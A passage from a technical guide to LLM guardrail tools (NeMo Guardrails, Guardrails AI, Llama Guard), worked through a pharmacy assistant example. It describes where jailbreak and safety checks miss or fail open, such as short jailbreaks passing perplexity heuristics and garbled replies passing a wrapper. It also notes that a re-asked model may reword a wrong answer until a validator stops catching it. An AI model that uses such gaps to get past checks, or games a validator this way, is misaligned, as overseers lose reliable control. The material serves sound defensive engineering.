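The pregnant customer from the first example asks about aspirin and wants some added to her order.

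1. The masking rail looks for personal details and finds none.
2. The content safety model allows the message.
3. The software finds the five closest examples, and the main model writes the label "ask about medicine in pregnancy".
4. The flow runs `notify_pharmacist`, a function that the pharmacy's developers wrote to put the conversation in the review queue.
5. The customer receives the fixed message.

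The main model has run once and given no medical advice. In NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, one labeling call took 0.48 seconds and used 524 tokens. A question that matches no flow can need three calls to the main model: one to label it, one to choose the next step and one to write the answer. The output rails run in addition to these calls.

The message in this example contains two requests but gets only one label. If the model had labeled it "add to order", the pregnancy flow would not have run, so the function that places orders needs its own check.

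The fact-checking rail in this configuration does nothing yet. According to Mintlify's *Fact Checking*, which documents an older version, the rail runs only after a flow sets the variable `$check_facts` to true, and it passes every answer when there are no retrieved passages to compare it with. If the leaflet search failed, the rail would therefore pass any answer, even though the assistant is most likely to guess in that situation.

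### LLMRails and IORails

The toolkit has two engines, the programs that carry out a configuration. LLMRails is the original and runs everything written in Colang. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes IORails as a faster engine for input, output and tool checks that calls each check's code directly instead of using Colang. The counts in the last row come from NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, which lists a rail once for each place it can run.

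| Feature | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog rails and custom code | Yes | No |
| Retrieval rails | Yes | No |
| Separate checks for each tool | No | Yes |
| Writing the answer while input checks run | No | Yes |
| Built-in checks it can run, out of 87 | 81 | 68 |

Developers can let the software choose the engine. It uses IORails if IORails can handle the whole configuration, and otherwise uses LLMRails and logs the reason. The pharmacy's configuration needs LLMRails because it includes the pregnancy flow and the fact-checking rail.

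With that choice, the software won't start if the pharmacy also adds one of the built-in checks for individual tools, because neither engine can run both that check and the pregnancy flow. The pharmacy would have to put the check inside its ordering function or run a second configuration for tool calls.

#### Parallel rails

Either engine can run several input checks, or several output checks, at the same time. If three input checks take 50, 80 and 120 milliseconds, the customer waits about 120 milliseconds instead of 250. The first check that blocks the message ends the process. NVIDIA recommends running checks in parallel when they mostly wait for another service and don't depend on each other.

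When checks run in parallel, one may mask a phone number while another is still reading the original message. NVIDIA therefore advises running checks in sequence if they change the text, and IORails turns off parallel running whenever any configured rail rewrites text.

#### Writing the answer before the input check is finished

IORails can also start the main model at the same time as the input checks, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. If the checks block the message before the answer is ready, the engine cancels the answer. If the answer is ready first, the engine holds it until the checks finish. Output checks follow as usual. With an input check of 0.3 seconds and an answer that takes 1 second, the customer waits 1 second instead of 1.3, plus the time for the output checks.

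As with OpenAI's parallel input checks, the model wastes work on blocked messages. NVIDIA gives the example of a service where 2% of requests are unsafe, so 98% get a faster answer and the other 2% of answers are discarded. The actual share discarded depends on how many messages the checks block, including false alarms. In the earlier example, the pharmacy's guard flagged 3,870 of 100,000 messages, so just under 4% of answers could be discarded. This feature is experimental and doesn't work when the answer appears word by word. It also turns off if an input rail rewrites the message, so the pharmacy would have to stop masking phone numbers to use it.

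### Scores, thresholds and decisions

Since version 0.24.0, released in 2026, the code behind a built-in rail must return a `RailOutcome`, which NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* limits to three decisions: allow, block or transform (rewrite the text). A rail that computes a score must itself compare the score with the threshold. It can attach the score as supporting information, but NVIDIA tells developers not to base later decisions on that information.

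Earlier versions of NeMo Guardrails accepted a number or a true-or-false value and converted it into a decision by a hidden rule, which made it easy to confuse a check where "true" meant safe with one where it meant unsafe. QuanTuring, a small company that builds AI systems for chip manufacturers, ran into a similar problem in version 0.21.0. The toolkit's self-check sends a model a yes-or-no question and treats "yes" as unsafe, so a developer who writes "Does this comply with policy?" will block the messages that comply. Explicit outcomes prevent this confusion in code, but a badly worded prompt can still cause it.

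The new format has no decision for "uncertain". With a threshold of 0.95, an answer with 94% confidence and one with 10% both become "block". Some of the built-in rails do compute a graded score before they decide:

| Built-in rail | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | How trustworthy an answer seems | 0.6 by default |
| AlignScore | How well an answer agrees with the retrieved passages | 0.5 |
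| Jailbreak heuristics | How predictable the text of a message is | 89.79 and 1,845.65 |
| Jailbreak model | Whether a classifier sees a jailbreak | None, the result is yes or no |
| Self-check of facts | Whether a language model thinks the passages support the answer | None, the result is yes or no |

#### Cleanlab

The company Cleanlab makes software that scores how far an answer can be trusted. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* demonstrates it on an online shop's assistant with a threshold of 0.7. An answer about refunds that followed the shop's policy scored 0.92 and went to the customer. Another answer said nose rings could not be returned, although the policy mentions only earrings. It scored 0.58, so the customer got a fallback message instead. A third answer said the assistant could not provide a phone number. Many people would find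 that answer acceptable, but it scored 0.45 and the customer again got the fallback message.

The fallback message promises to connect the customer with another agent, but the published flow only displays the text and stops. The developer has to write the part that contacts someone. (The flow also calls the message by a slightly different name from the one it defines, so copying it unchanged will probably fail.)

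The default threshold in NVIDIA's *Cleanlab Integration* is 0.6, and developers change it by rewriting the flow. NVIDIA reports no error rate for 0.6 or 0.7, so the pharmacy would need labeled answers to choose its own threshold. Both examples predate version 0.24.0. Flows that read the score directly may need changes now that built-in rails return a `RailOutcome`.

#### Fact-checking

AlignScore uses a small language model to score how consistent an answer is with the retrieved passages. The self-check asks a large model whether the passages support the answer. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* warns that the self-check's performance depends heavily on how well that model follows the prompt. For answers without source passages, a separate rail samples two extra answers by default and asks a model whether all three agree. It uses the same idea as semantic entropy, but three answers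 give a much rougher estimate than ten.

#### Jailbreak detection

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two heuristics based on perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well. The first divides a message's length by its perplexity and blocks the message if the result is above 89.79. On NVIDIA's data, this caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of other prompts. It catches long, predictable prompts. A message of length 100 would trigger it only if its perplexity were below about 1.1, meaning the text was almost perfectly predictable. Ordinary pharmacy questions would therefore rarely cause false alarms, but short jailbreaks would also get through.

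The second heuristic looks for gibberish at the start or end of a message, which is typical of machine-generated jailbreaks. It caught 49 of 50 such attacks and flagged only 0.04% of other prompts. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed that it would catch 49 of them. Only a test on new attacks would show how well it works. Both heuristics are for English text and raise many more false alarms on other languages and on code.

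#### Adding a review band

To send doubtful messages to a pharmacist, the developer can write a function that returns a score and let a flow act on it. NVIDIA still allows this for custom code, as long as the flow uses the number explicitly. With the thresholds from the earlier cost example, the flow could look like this:

```
define bot hand over to pharmacist
  "I can't answer this reliably. A pharmacist will reply."

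define subflow check message risk
  $risk = execute score_message

  if $risk > 0.80
    bot refuse to respond
    stop

  if $risk > 0.01
    execute notify_pharmacist
    bot hand over to pharmacist
    stop
```

The developer adds `check message risk` to the list of input rails. Messages with a risk of 0.01 or less continue to the next check. The application can abstain from answering in the same way, using an output rail that stops when confidence in the answer is too low.

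Besides the flow, which is the easy part, the pharmacy has to write `score_message`, calibrate its scores, and build the review queue with its deadlines and deputies. The flow needs Colang, so it runs only on LLMRails. IORails returns a fixed refusal when a check blocks a message, so the application has to handle any hand-off. To support this, the toolkit can run the checks without generating an answer. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.21.0 list the possible results as passed, modified and blocked, so the application still needs its own score to tell a doubtful message from a forbidden one.

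### What happens when a check breaks

Neither engine normally lets content through when a check crashes. LLMRails replaces the answer with an error message. IORails blocks the content, marks the check as failed and returns an error message. In both engines, some errors from the model provider go straight to the application, which has to handle them.

Some of this protection is new in version 0.24.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Previously, the software could treat a check as passed if it could not read the content safety model's reply. It could also return a pass when the requested checks could not run on the given messages. IORails now distinguishes a failure of the check itself from a policy violation. Without that distinction, if the pharmacy sent every blocked message to a pharmacist, an outage would fill the review queue with ordinary questions.

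Individual rails also differ in whether they fail open or closed. The jailbreak model always fails closed, and developers can't change that. It also blocks messages longer than 2,048 tokens, whereas earlier versions read only the beginning of a long message and could let the rest through unchecked. A rail for a product from the security company F5 lets the developer choose between failing open and failing closed. In code from before version 0.24, reproduced in Mintlify's *Retrieval Rails*, AlignScore failed open if its server was unavailable and the developer had set no fallback. It returned a perfect score of 1.0, with the comment "Assume OK if we can't verify". Before launch, the pharmacy should disconnect each check in turn and see what the customer receives.

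### Measured results

Rebedea and colleagues tested the first version of NeMo Guardrails in 2023 on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone refused 93% of the harmful prompts. Adding a self-check on both input and output raised this to close to 99%, but also blocked 2% of the harmless prompts. For the older text-davinci-003, the same checks raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 24% to 97% and blocked 5% of the harmless ones. The fact-checking rail was right about 80% of the time on a balanced set of supported and unsupported answers. These figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that extra checks help a weakly trained model far more than a well-trained one.

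NVIDIA later measured newer guard models on 215 of its own test conversations, with a language model as judge. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports these results for an assistant based on Llama 3.1 70B:

| Checks | Violations detected | Average time | Slowest 5% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
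| Content safety | 83.0% | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
| Content safety and jailbreaks | 89.1% | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
| Content safety, jailbreaks and topic | 98.9% | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

Missed violations fell from 25% to about 1%, while responses took roughly half a second longer. The improvement from each check depends on the mix of test conversations. For example, the topic check would have added little if few conversations had been off topic. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a system that refused everything would detect every violation.

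The evidence for running five guardrails is weaker. NVIDIA states on its product page that running up to five in parallel raises policy compliance by a factor of 1.5 and adds about half a second of latency, but the headline above that claim gives a factor of 1.4. The page doesn't describe the test. A 1.5-fold increase is possible only if compliance started at 67% or less, so the figure can't come from the same baseline as the table. The figure also doesn't account for the false alarms that build up across five checks.

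### The cost of extra model calls

Rebedea and colleagues acknowledged that a guarded answer took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary one. The three calls that produced the label, the next step and the answer had to run one after another because each depended on the one before.

NVIDIA has since added several ways to reduce the delay, but fewer to reduce the number of calls. One setting combines the three steps into a single call, and another matches messages to intents using embeddings alone. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.18.0 added a cache for guard models' verdicts, which saves calls when customers send identical messages. Parallel rails, added in version 0.15.0 according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes for NeMo Microservices*, shorten the wait but don't save calls. Speculative generation, added in version 0.22.0, shortens the wait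 further but makes blocked messages more expensive.

The checks also take less compute than they used to. In VentureBeat's *Nvidia boosts agentic AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, an NVIDIA executive recalled that people at first used larger language models as guardrails. The content safety and topic models in NVIDIA's test have 8 billion parameters each. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends the perplexity heuristics as a fast alternative to a self-check that needs little compute, but their speed depends on the hardware. In NVIDIA's tests, they took an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about 2 seconds on a CPU.

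QuanTuring, which belongs to NVIDIA's program for startups, measured how much time a self-check adds on a single graphics card. The same 8-billion-parameter model answered the questions and checked the input. For ordinary technical questions, the check added 123 milliseconds to answers that took almost 6 seconds, or 2.1%. For harmless questions about security, it added 1 millisecond, so normal variation in response times was probably about as large as the effect. The check blocked 42 of 45 attacks and none of 90 acceptable requests, but the attacks and requests together came from only 45 different questions, each asked three times. QuanTuring estimated that with slower software running the model, an input check and an output check together would add 6 seconds, or 21%.

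## Guardrails AI: validating and repairing outputs

Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library from a company of the same name, works on one model call at a time, while NeMo Guardrails controls the steps of a conversation. Guardrails AI tests text or structured data and can repair what fails. A guard is a set of validators around a model call. Guards can check both the messages going into a model and the answers coming out, according to *guardrails-ai*, the project's page on the public package index PyPI.

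In July 2026, PyPI listed about 65 validators. Some check simple rules, such as whether a number lies between two limits. Others run a classifier or call another language model, and one runs an early version of Llama Guard. The names can be misleading. For example, `mentions-drugs` passes only text that contains no drug names, so it would reject most of the pharmacy assistant's useful answers.

### One order through a guard

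A customer writes: "Two packs of ibuprofen and some aspirin, please." The ordering software needs a list of products and quantities. The developer describes one line of that list with Pydantic, a Python library for defining data formats, and attaches a validator to the quantity:

```python
class OrderLine(BaseModel):
    item: str
    quantity: int = Field(
        validators=[ValidRange(min=1, max=3, on_fail="reask")]
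    )
```

1. The guard sends the message and the required format to the model. If the model supports function calling, which returns data in a fixed format, the library uses that. Otherwise it adds the format to the prompt.
2. The model returns 2 packs of ibuprofen and 0 packs of aspirin, because the customer gave no number for the aspirin.
3. The library checks the structure. Both quantities are whole numbers, so the order passes. The word "some" would have failed here.
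4. The range validator accepts the 2 and rejects the 0.
5. The failure action is a re-ask, so the library tells the model what was wrong and requests a new order.
6. The model changes the 0 to a 1. The order now passes every check and goes to the ordering software.

The customer never asked for one pack. The model guessed, and the guard accepted the guess because 1 is within the limits.

### What each failure action does

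Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* describes eight actions. The last column shows what each would do with the 0 packs of aspirin.

| Action | What the library does | Result for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | Sends the error message to the model and requests a new output | Probably 1 pack, a guess |
| Fix | Uses a corrected value supplied by the validator | 1 pack, if the validator picks the nearest allowed number |
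| Filter | Removes the field that failed | A line for aspirin with no quantity |
| Refrain | Returns nothing | No order, not even the ibuprofen |
| Exception | Raises an error | The application decides |
| No-op | Logs the failure and changes nothing | An order for 0 packs |
| Fix, then re-ask | Corrects the value, checks it again and re-asks only if it still fails | 1 pack, without a second model call |
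| Custom | Runs a function that the developer wrote | For example, a question to the customer |

The default action is no-op, so if a developer installs a validator without setting an action, the library logs the failure and returns the text unchanged. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a guard finds a name and an email address, marks the validation as failed and returns the text with both still in it. The application has to check whether validation failed. With "fix", the library replaces the details with placeholders and marks the validation as passed. Counting only failed validations therefore misses the problems the library repaired, although the log of failures includes them.

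Repairs can also change what a text means. One validator deletes sentences it classifies as unsupported by the source documents. If the leaflet search missed the passage about pregnancy, this validator could delete a correct warning from the assistant's answer. For medicine questions, withholding the whole answer would be safer.

The choice of action also affects whether an answer can be streamed, or shown while the model is still writing it. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, only no-op and exceptions work with streaming. A pharmacy that wants to repair or withhold answers has to wait for the complete text. Even with exceptions, a customer may have read the start of a bad answer before the error stops it.

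For complex applications, the company recommends raising exceptions rather than re-asking the model or fixing the output, because the application can then respond differently to each kind of failure. The pharmacy could ask the customer about a missing quantity and send a possible drug interaction to a pharmacist.

### Refrain is not a response to doubt

A failed check triggers refrain regardless of the model's confidence in its output. If a customer clearly asks for ten packs of aspirin, the range validator rejects the number even if the model's confidence is very high. A guess of one pack passes even when the model had almost no evidence for it.

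A developer can use the "refrain" action to withhold uncertain answers by writing a validator that fails when confidence in the answer is below a threshold. The application has to supply the confidence score, for example from semantic entropy, because a validator receives only the value to check and any extra data the application passes to it. With a threshold of 0.95 and the action "refrain", the library would abstain according to Chow's rule if the scores are calibrated.

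### Validators that take a threshold

Several validators take a number as a setting, but not all of these numbers are confidence thresholds. The toxicity validators' thresholds apply to a confidence score, while the limits of 1 and 3 in the pharmacy's order apply to the quantity itself.

One of these validators runs a small classifier that gives a confidence score for each of seven labels, including threat, insult and obscenity. According to Guardrails AI, the text fails if any label scores above the threshold, which is 0.5 by default because that worked best in the company's experiments. The developer can have the validator check the whole text or each sentence separately.

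False alarms add up across labels and sentences, as they do across several checks. A ten-sentence answer checked against seven labels has 70 chances to fail. If each label wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable sentences and the errors were independent, about 6.8% of acceptable ten-sentence answers would fail.

Another version asks a language model, by default Claude Haiku 4.5, to score the text. Guardrails AI also calls this score a confidence, and the default threshold is again 0.5. The same threshold doesn't make the two validators equally strict, because one score comes from a trained classifier and the other from a general model's judgment. The documentation is inconsistent even for a single validator. *Check whether an LLM-generated response contains toxic language*, an older Guardrails AI walkthrough, gives a default of 0.25. Developers should therefore set the threshold explicitly.

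The pass-or-fail decision doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a clear one, as with NeMo Guardrails' built-in rails. A custom function can't catch text that barely passed, because the library calls it only after a failure. Databricks' *Guardrails AI scorers*, which explains how to use the validators for evaluation, gives an example with a threshold of 0.7 and a result of "yes" or "no".

The pharmacy can still build a review band by using the same validator in two guards, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8. Text that passes both goes out, text that fails both gets a refusal, and text that fails only the stricter guard goes to a pharmacist.

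### When re-asking makes things worse

Re-asking works well for errors the model can correct from the information it has, such as a missing bracket or a date in the wrong format. It works badly if the information is missing or the validator is mistaken.

The developer limits re-asks with the `num_reasks` setting so the library won't loop forever. But some checks can never pass together. Suppose one validator limits answers to 300 characters and another requires a safety notice of 350 characters. With a limit of three re-asks, the model writes four failing answers while the customer waits. The application also needs a rule for what happens after the last failure.

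Data with the wrong structure follows a separate rule: the library repeats the call automatically, as it does after a connection error, and waits longer each time, up to 60 seconds. If the waits started at one second and doubled, they would add up to 63 seconds after six retries. That delay may be acceptable for an overnight job, but a customer in a chat would probably leave before it ended.

A re-ask can also produce a useless output that passes validation. In one of Guardrails AI's own examples, the prompt asks for a made-up person and email address, and the validator forbids personal data. The validator wrongly rejected the first output, since a fictional person's details are not anyone's personal data. After one re-ask, the model returned `<PERSON>` and `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`, which passed.

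In another published example, the output passes validation but loses information. The order is for "a burger with two large fries and a coke zero", and the validated result lists two fries without the size because the format has no field for it. If a pharmacy's format had no field for tablet strength, a request for 75 mg aspirin could become an order for "aspirin", and every validator would pass it.

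The most serious problem is that repeated attempts give a wrong answer repeated chances to get past the check. Suppose the model always gets a certain dose wrong, and a validator catches 80% of such answers. With refrain, 20% of the wrong answers reach customers. With up to three re-asks, the share is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

if the validator's chance of catching each new answer is independent of the others. In practice it may catch the same mistake every time, which would keep the share near 20%. But the model also sees the reason for each failure, and it may reword the answer until the validator no longer notices the mistake. For doses, the pharmacy should allow at most one re-ask and then call a pharmacist.

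### Two security problems in 2026

Until August 2026, developers installed validators from the Guardrails Hub, the company's own registry. The install command had a flaw, CVE-2026-31233, which affects versions up to 0.6.7 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) explains that the command downloaded a description of the package from the Hub and ran whatever script the description named, without checking it properly. Anyone able to publish a malicious package on the Hub could therefore run code on the computers of people who installed it.

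That version was already old when OSV published its entry in June. However, the security company Snyk's page on the package, *guardrails-ai*, lists a code-injection flaw in every version, including 0.10.2 from June 4. This could be a different flaw, or Snyk may not have recorded the fix. A security team should find out which is true before relying on either database. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* also includes a similar, earlier flaw from 2024 that let a malicious XML file run code in versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10.

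The other problem in 2026 was a malicious version of the library, 0.10.1, which an attacker published on PyPI on May 11 at about 6 p.m. Pacific time. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI then quarantined the project. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 are safe. Anyone who installed 0.10.1 should replace every password and access key stored on that machine and check their GitHub account for unfamiliar repositories and automated jobs.

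The maintainers found no sign that the malicious version had contacted their servers or that user data had left through their systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker would more likely send stolen keys to a server they control. On May 13, the maintainers also canceled all access keys for the Hub and for Snowglobe, the company's tool for testing agents with simulated users, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41973 · Pypi · Guardrails Ai*.

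### The end of the Hub and of hosted models

Version 0.11.0 moved the validators from the Hub to PyPI. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* gives `pip install guardrails-ai-detect-pii` as the new command for the personal-data validator. Developers no longer need an access key to install validators, but they have to change the import lines in their code. The move gets rid of the Hub's flawed installation command, but another malicious release is still possible, since the attack in May took place on PyPI. The pharmacy should pin every package to an exact version and test new versions before adopting them.

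The company also shut down the servers that ran models for some validators, a service that Guardrails AI (2024) had introduced as a free preview. Users now have to run those models on their own machines or set up their own server. This means more work and hardware for the pharmacy, but its customers' messages no longer have to go to Guardrails AI for checking.

The migration guide gives August 6, 2026 as the final date for both the Hub and the hosted models. AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a conference organizer's profile of the company, gives August 25 and cites company sources checked on August 28. The company probably postponed the shutdown, since sources checked after both dates are more likely to show the final one. Whichever date is right, software that still depends on either service needs to migrate.

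### After the Harvey acquisition

On September 9, 2026, Harvey (2026), which makes AI software for lawyers, announced that it had acquired Guardrails AI. The founders, Shreya Rajpal and Zayd Simjee, and their team joined Harvey to work on its agents, which carry out legal tasks over hours or days. Harvey said that developers were downloading the library more than 250,000 times a month, but did not commit in the announcement to maintaining it. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (2026) reports that Harvey's chief executive looks mainly for strong teams, rather than particular products, when buying companies.

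The early signs for the library are poor. In October, *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from the software project tracker Beam, listed the last code change as August 26. So the library had no changes, and almost certainly no new release, in the first weeks after the acquisition. Beam still described the project as maintained but "stalling". A few weeks without changes are normal after an acquisition, so this doesn't prove that Harvey has abandoned the library.

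Existing validators will keep working without new releases until a change in Python or in a model provider's API breaks them. Security fixes are more urgent, because the library handles customers' messages and often has access to the model's API keys. Its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone copy and repair the code, so the pharmacy could maintain its own version. If the pharmacy uses only a range check and a few text patterns, rewriting those in its own software would be less work.

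## Llama Guard: classifying content as safe or unsafe

NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI can both run third-party checks. One of the best known is Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta with downloadable weights. A Llama Guard model classifies a conversation as safe or unsafe. The pharmacy's own software then has to block the message, send it to a pharmacist or show the customer something else. Meta has a separate tool for coordinating several guard models, LlamaFirewall, which it released together with Llama Guard 4, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*.

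### The prompt and the verdict

An application uses Llama Guard by sending it a prompt. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, divide this prompt into four parts:

1. **Task.** This part tells the model whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's.
2. **Policy.** A numbered list names the categories of unsafe content, with descriptions if the developer wants them.
3. **Conversation.** The application inserts one or more messages.
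4. **Output format.** The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

The current template, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, has the model assess only the last message from the side being checked, either the customer or the assistant. The application leaves out the assistant's answer when checking a customer's message, but includes the customer's question when checking an answer, because a reply like "Yes, two is fine" is unclear without it.

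If a customer asks for help forging a prescription, the reply should look like this:

```
unsafe
S2
```

S2 is the code for non-violent crimes, which include fraud. The codes let the pharmacy respond differently to different problems:

| Code | Example | What the pharmacy's software could do |
|---|---|---|
| S2, non-violent crimes | A request for a forged prescription | Send a fixed refusal |
| S6, specialized advice | An answer recommending a dose for one customer | Hold the answer for a pharmacist |
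| S7, privacy | An answer containing another customer's address | Block the answer and alert staff |
| S11, suicide and self-harm | A message about taking an overdose on purpose | Show a crisis line and alert a pharmacist |

A verdict can list several codes, so the software also needs an order of priority.

An input check stops a harmful request before the assistant processes it, while an output check lets the assistant try to answer an unsafe question safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more than output checks did but also caused more refusals. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends filtering all inputs and outputs and combining Meta's tools with other guardrails.

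### Versions from 2023 to 2025

| Version | Release | Base model | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Six categories, English text |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Newer base model |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 categories, eight languages, checks on search and code tools |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2024 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 13 categories, small enough for phones and similar devices |
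| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | Text with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | 14 categories, text with several images |

Details of the middle versions come from OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*, VIPS's *Llama Guard 3* and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. Since Llama Guard 3, the categories have followed a list from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, with one added category for attacks on tools that run code.

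Meta built the latest version of Llama Guard from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. Each of Scout's expert layers has one shared block that processes every token and a router that chooses among 16 other blocks. Meta removed the router and those 16 blocks, then trained the remaining model to classify content.

Meta tested how well the new model judges answers. The Llama Guard 3 figures below are calculated from the differences Meta reports, and the image figures are for its Vision version.

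| Test | Miss rate, version 4 | Miss rate, version 3 | False-alarm rate, version 4 | False-alarm rate, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 31% | 35% | 11% | 14% |
| Seven other languages | 57% | 55% | 3% | 4% |
| One image | 59% | 69% | 9% | 9% |
| Several images | 39% | 59% | 9% | 10% |

Llama Guard 4 is clearly better than the older model with images, only slightly better with English text, and no better with other languages. It does better on several images partly because the older model could process only the last one. Meta advises developers to use Llama Guard 4 with English text and to do their own testing for other languages. Some of the pharmacy's customers write in Polish, which was not among the seven languages tested.

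The error rates for English text would be a serious problem for the pharmacy. If 1,000 of its 100,000 daily answers were harmful, Llama Guard 4 would catch 690 of them but also flag 10,890 acceptable answers. Only 6% of its flags would be correct, and the pharmacists would receive almost six times as many as they can review.

Yet Meta's own earlier results, in *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, were much better. Llama Guard 3 missed 7% of harmful English answers and flagged 4% of acceptable ones. The later test gave 13 categories equal weight, so poor results in rare categories counted more, and it may have used harder examples. Hu measured a 34.5% miss rate for Llama Guard 3 in Safety-Flag, close to the later figure. The pharmacy should therefore treat Meta's earlier figures as a best case until it has tested the model on its own conversations.

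Llama Guard 4 appears to be the latest version as of December 2026. The menu on Meta's developer site lists Llama Guard 4 but no successor, on a page that also lists models from August 2026. Meta's new open models are named Muse instead of Llama. In *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, Meta recommends using Muse Glimmer with additional guardrails but doesn't name a guard model. Other companies have continued to release guard models. For example, Mistral AI presents one for text and images in *Introducing Shieldstral*.

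### The probability of the first word

Llama Guard writes a verdict, but Inan and colleagues also used the probability that its first word is "unsafe" as a score. Meta describes the same method for Llama Guard 3.

The score has to be the probability of "unsafe", even when the model writes "safe". A developer who instead records the probability of whichever word the model wrote would give a clearly safe message and a clearly unsafe one the same score, perhaps 0.98.

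The category codes have no such score. To get a score for one category, Inan and colleagues listed only that category in the prompt and read the probability of "unsafe". Scoring all 14 categories this way would take 14 calls. The pharmacy might do it only for self-harm, where it would want a much lower threshold than for other categories.

Since Liu and colleagues found these scores overconfident, the pharmacy would have to calibrate them before applying thresholds based on costs.

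### How a wrapper can lose the score

Many developers use guard models through a wrapper, code that gives different models a common interface. One example is any-guardrail, an open-source library from Mozilla.ai. According to Mozilla.ai's *Types*, every guardrail in the library returns the same kind of result, so developers can swap one for another without changing their application. The result includes a field for a score.

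According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, this field is always empty for Llama Guard 3. The wrapper has the model write its verdict, searches the text for "unsafe" and returns true or false with any category codes. It doesn't return the probabilities the model computed.

Suppose four messages have probabilities of 0.001, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.99 of being unsafe. If the model always writes the more likely word, the wrapper passes the first two and rejects the others. The pharmacy's review band is 0.01 to 0.80, so the middle two should go to a pharmacist, but the application can't distinguish them from the clear cases.

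The search for "unsafe" also fails open, which a developer could easily overlook. The wrapper treats any reply without that word as a pass, so an empty or garbled reply would let the message through.

Getting the score back takes only a few lines if the pharmacy runs the model itself:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1]

pair = torch.stack([logits[safe_id], logits[unsafe_id]])
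p_unsafe = torch.softmax(pair, dim=0)[1].item()
```

`safe_id` and `unsafe_id` are the positions of the two words in the model's vocabulary. The input has to end immediately before the verdict. If the model normally writes a line break first, the developer must add it to the prompt, or the code will read the probabilities at the wrong place.

The wrapper doesn't support Llama Guard 4, because the library lacks the image-processing software the model needs. For Llama Guard 3, Mozilla.ai reports these results, all based on the written verdict:

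| Dataset | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | F1 | 0.841 |
| WildGuardMix | F1 | 0.830 |
| Aegis | F1 | 0.765 |
| JailbreakBench (JBB) | F1 | 0.891 |
| XSTest | False-alarm rate | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench | False-alarm rate | 12.6% |

XSTest and OR-Bench both contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, yet the false-alarm rate is more than four times as high on OR-Bench. Part of the difference could be chance, since the OR-Bench result matches 12 false alarms in only 95 prompts. Mozilla.ai also doesn't specify whether it tested the 1-billion-parameter or the 8-billion-parameter version, so it's hard to use the table to choose between them.

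Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. By that rule, none of these results are directly comparable with those from Safety-Flag.

### Changing the policy in the prompt

Because the policy is part of the prompt, a developer can remove, reword or add categories without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues trained the first version to handle such changes. In some training examples, they removed categories the content did not violate. In others, they removed every category it did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model would have to rely on the list in the prompt instead of a memorized one.

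They tested the result on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labeled under its own policy, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC summarizes, over all thresholds, how much of the harmful content a guard catches and how many of its flags are correct. A perfect guard scores 1.

| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions | 0.847 |
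| Llama Guard with descriptions and two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

The new descriptions helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which included acceptable content that was easy to mistake for a violation. If the pharmacy rewrites a category, it should add similar examples from its own conversations.

This test was fairly easy, since both policies cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. It gives little reason to expect that Llama Guard could enforce an unrelated rule, such as "Never discuss a prescription before the customer has logged in." Ordinary code can check much more reliably whether the customer has logged in.

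When prompting is not enough, developers can train Llama Guard further. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and AI models, Llama Guard trained on 20% of the training data did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

### What the hazard categories leave out

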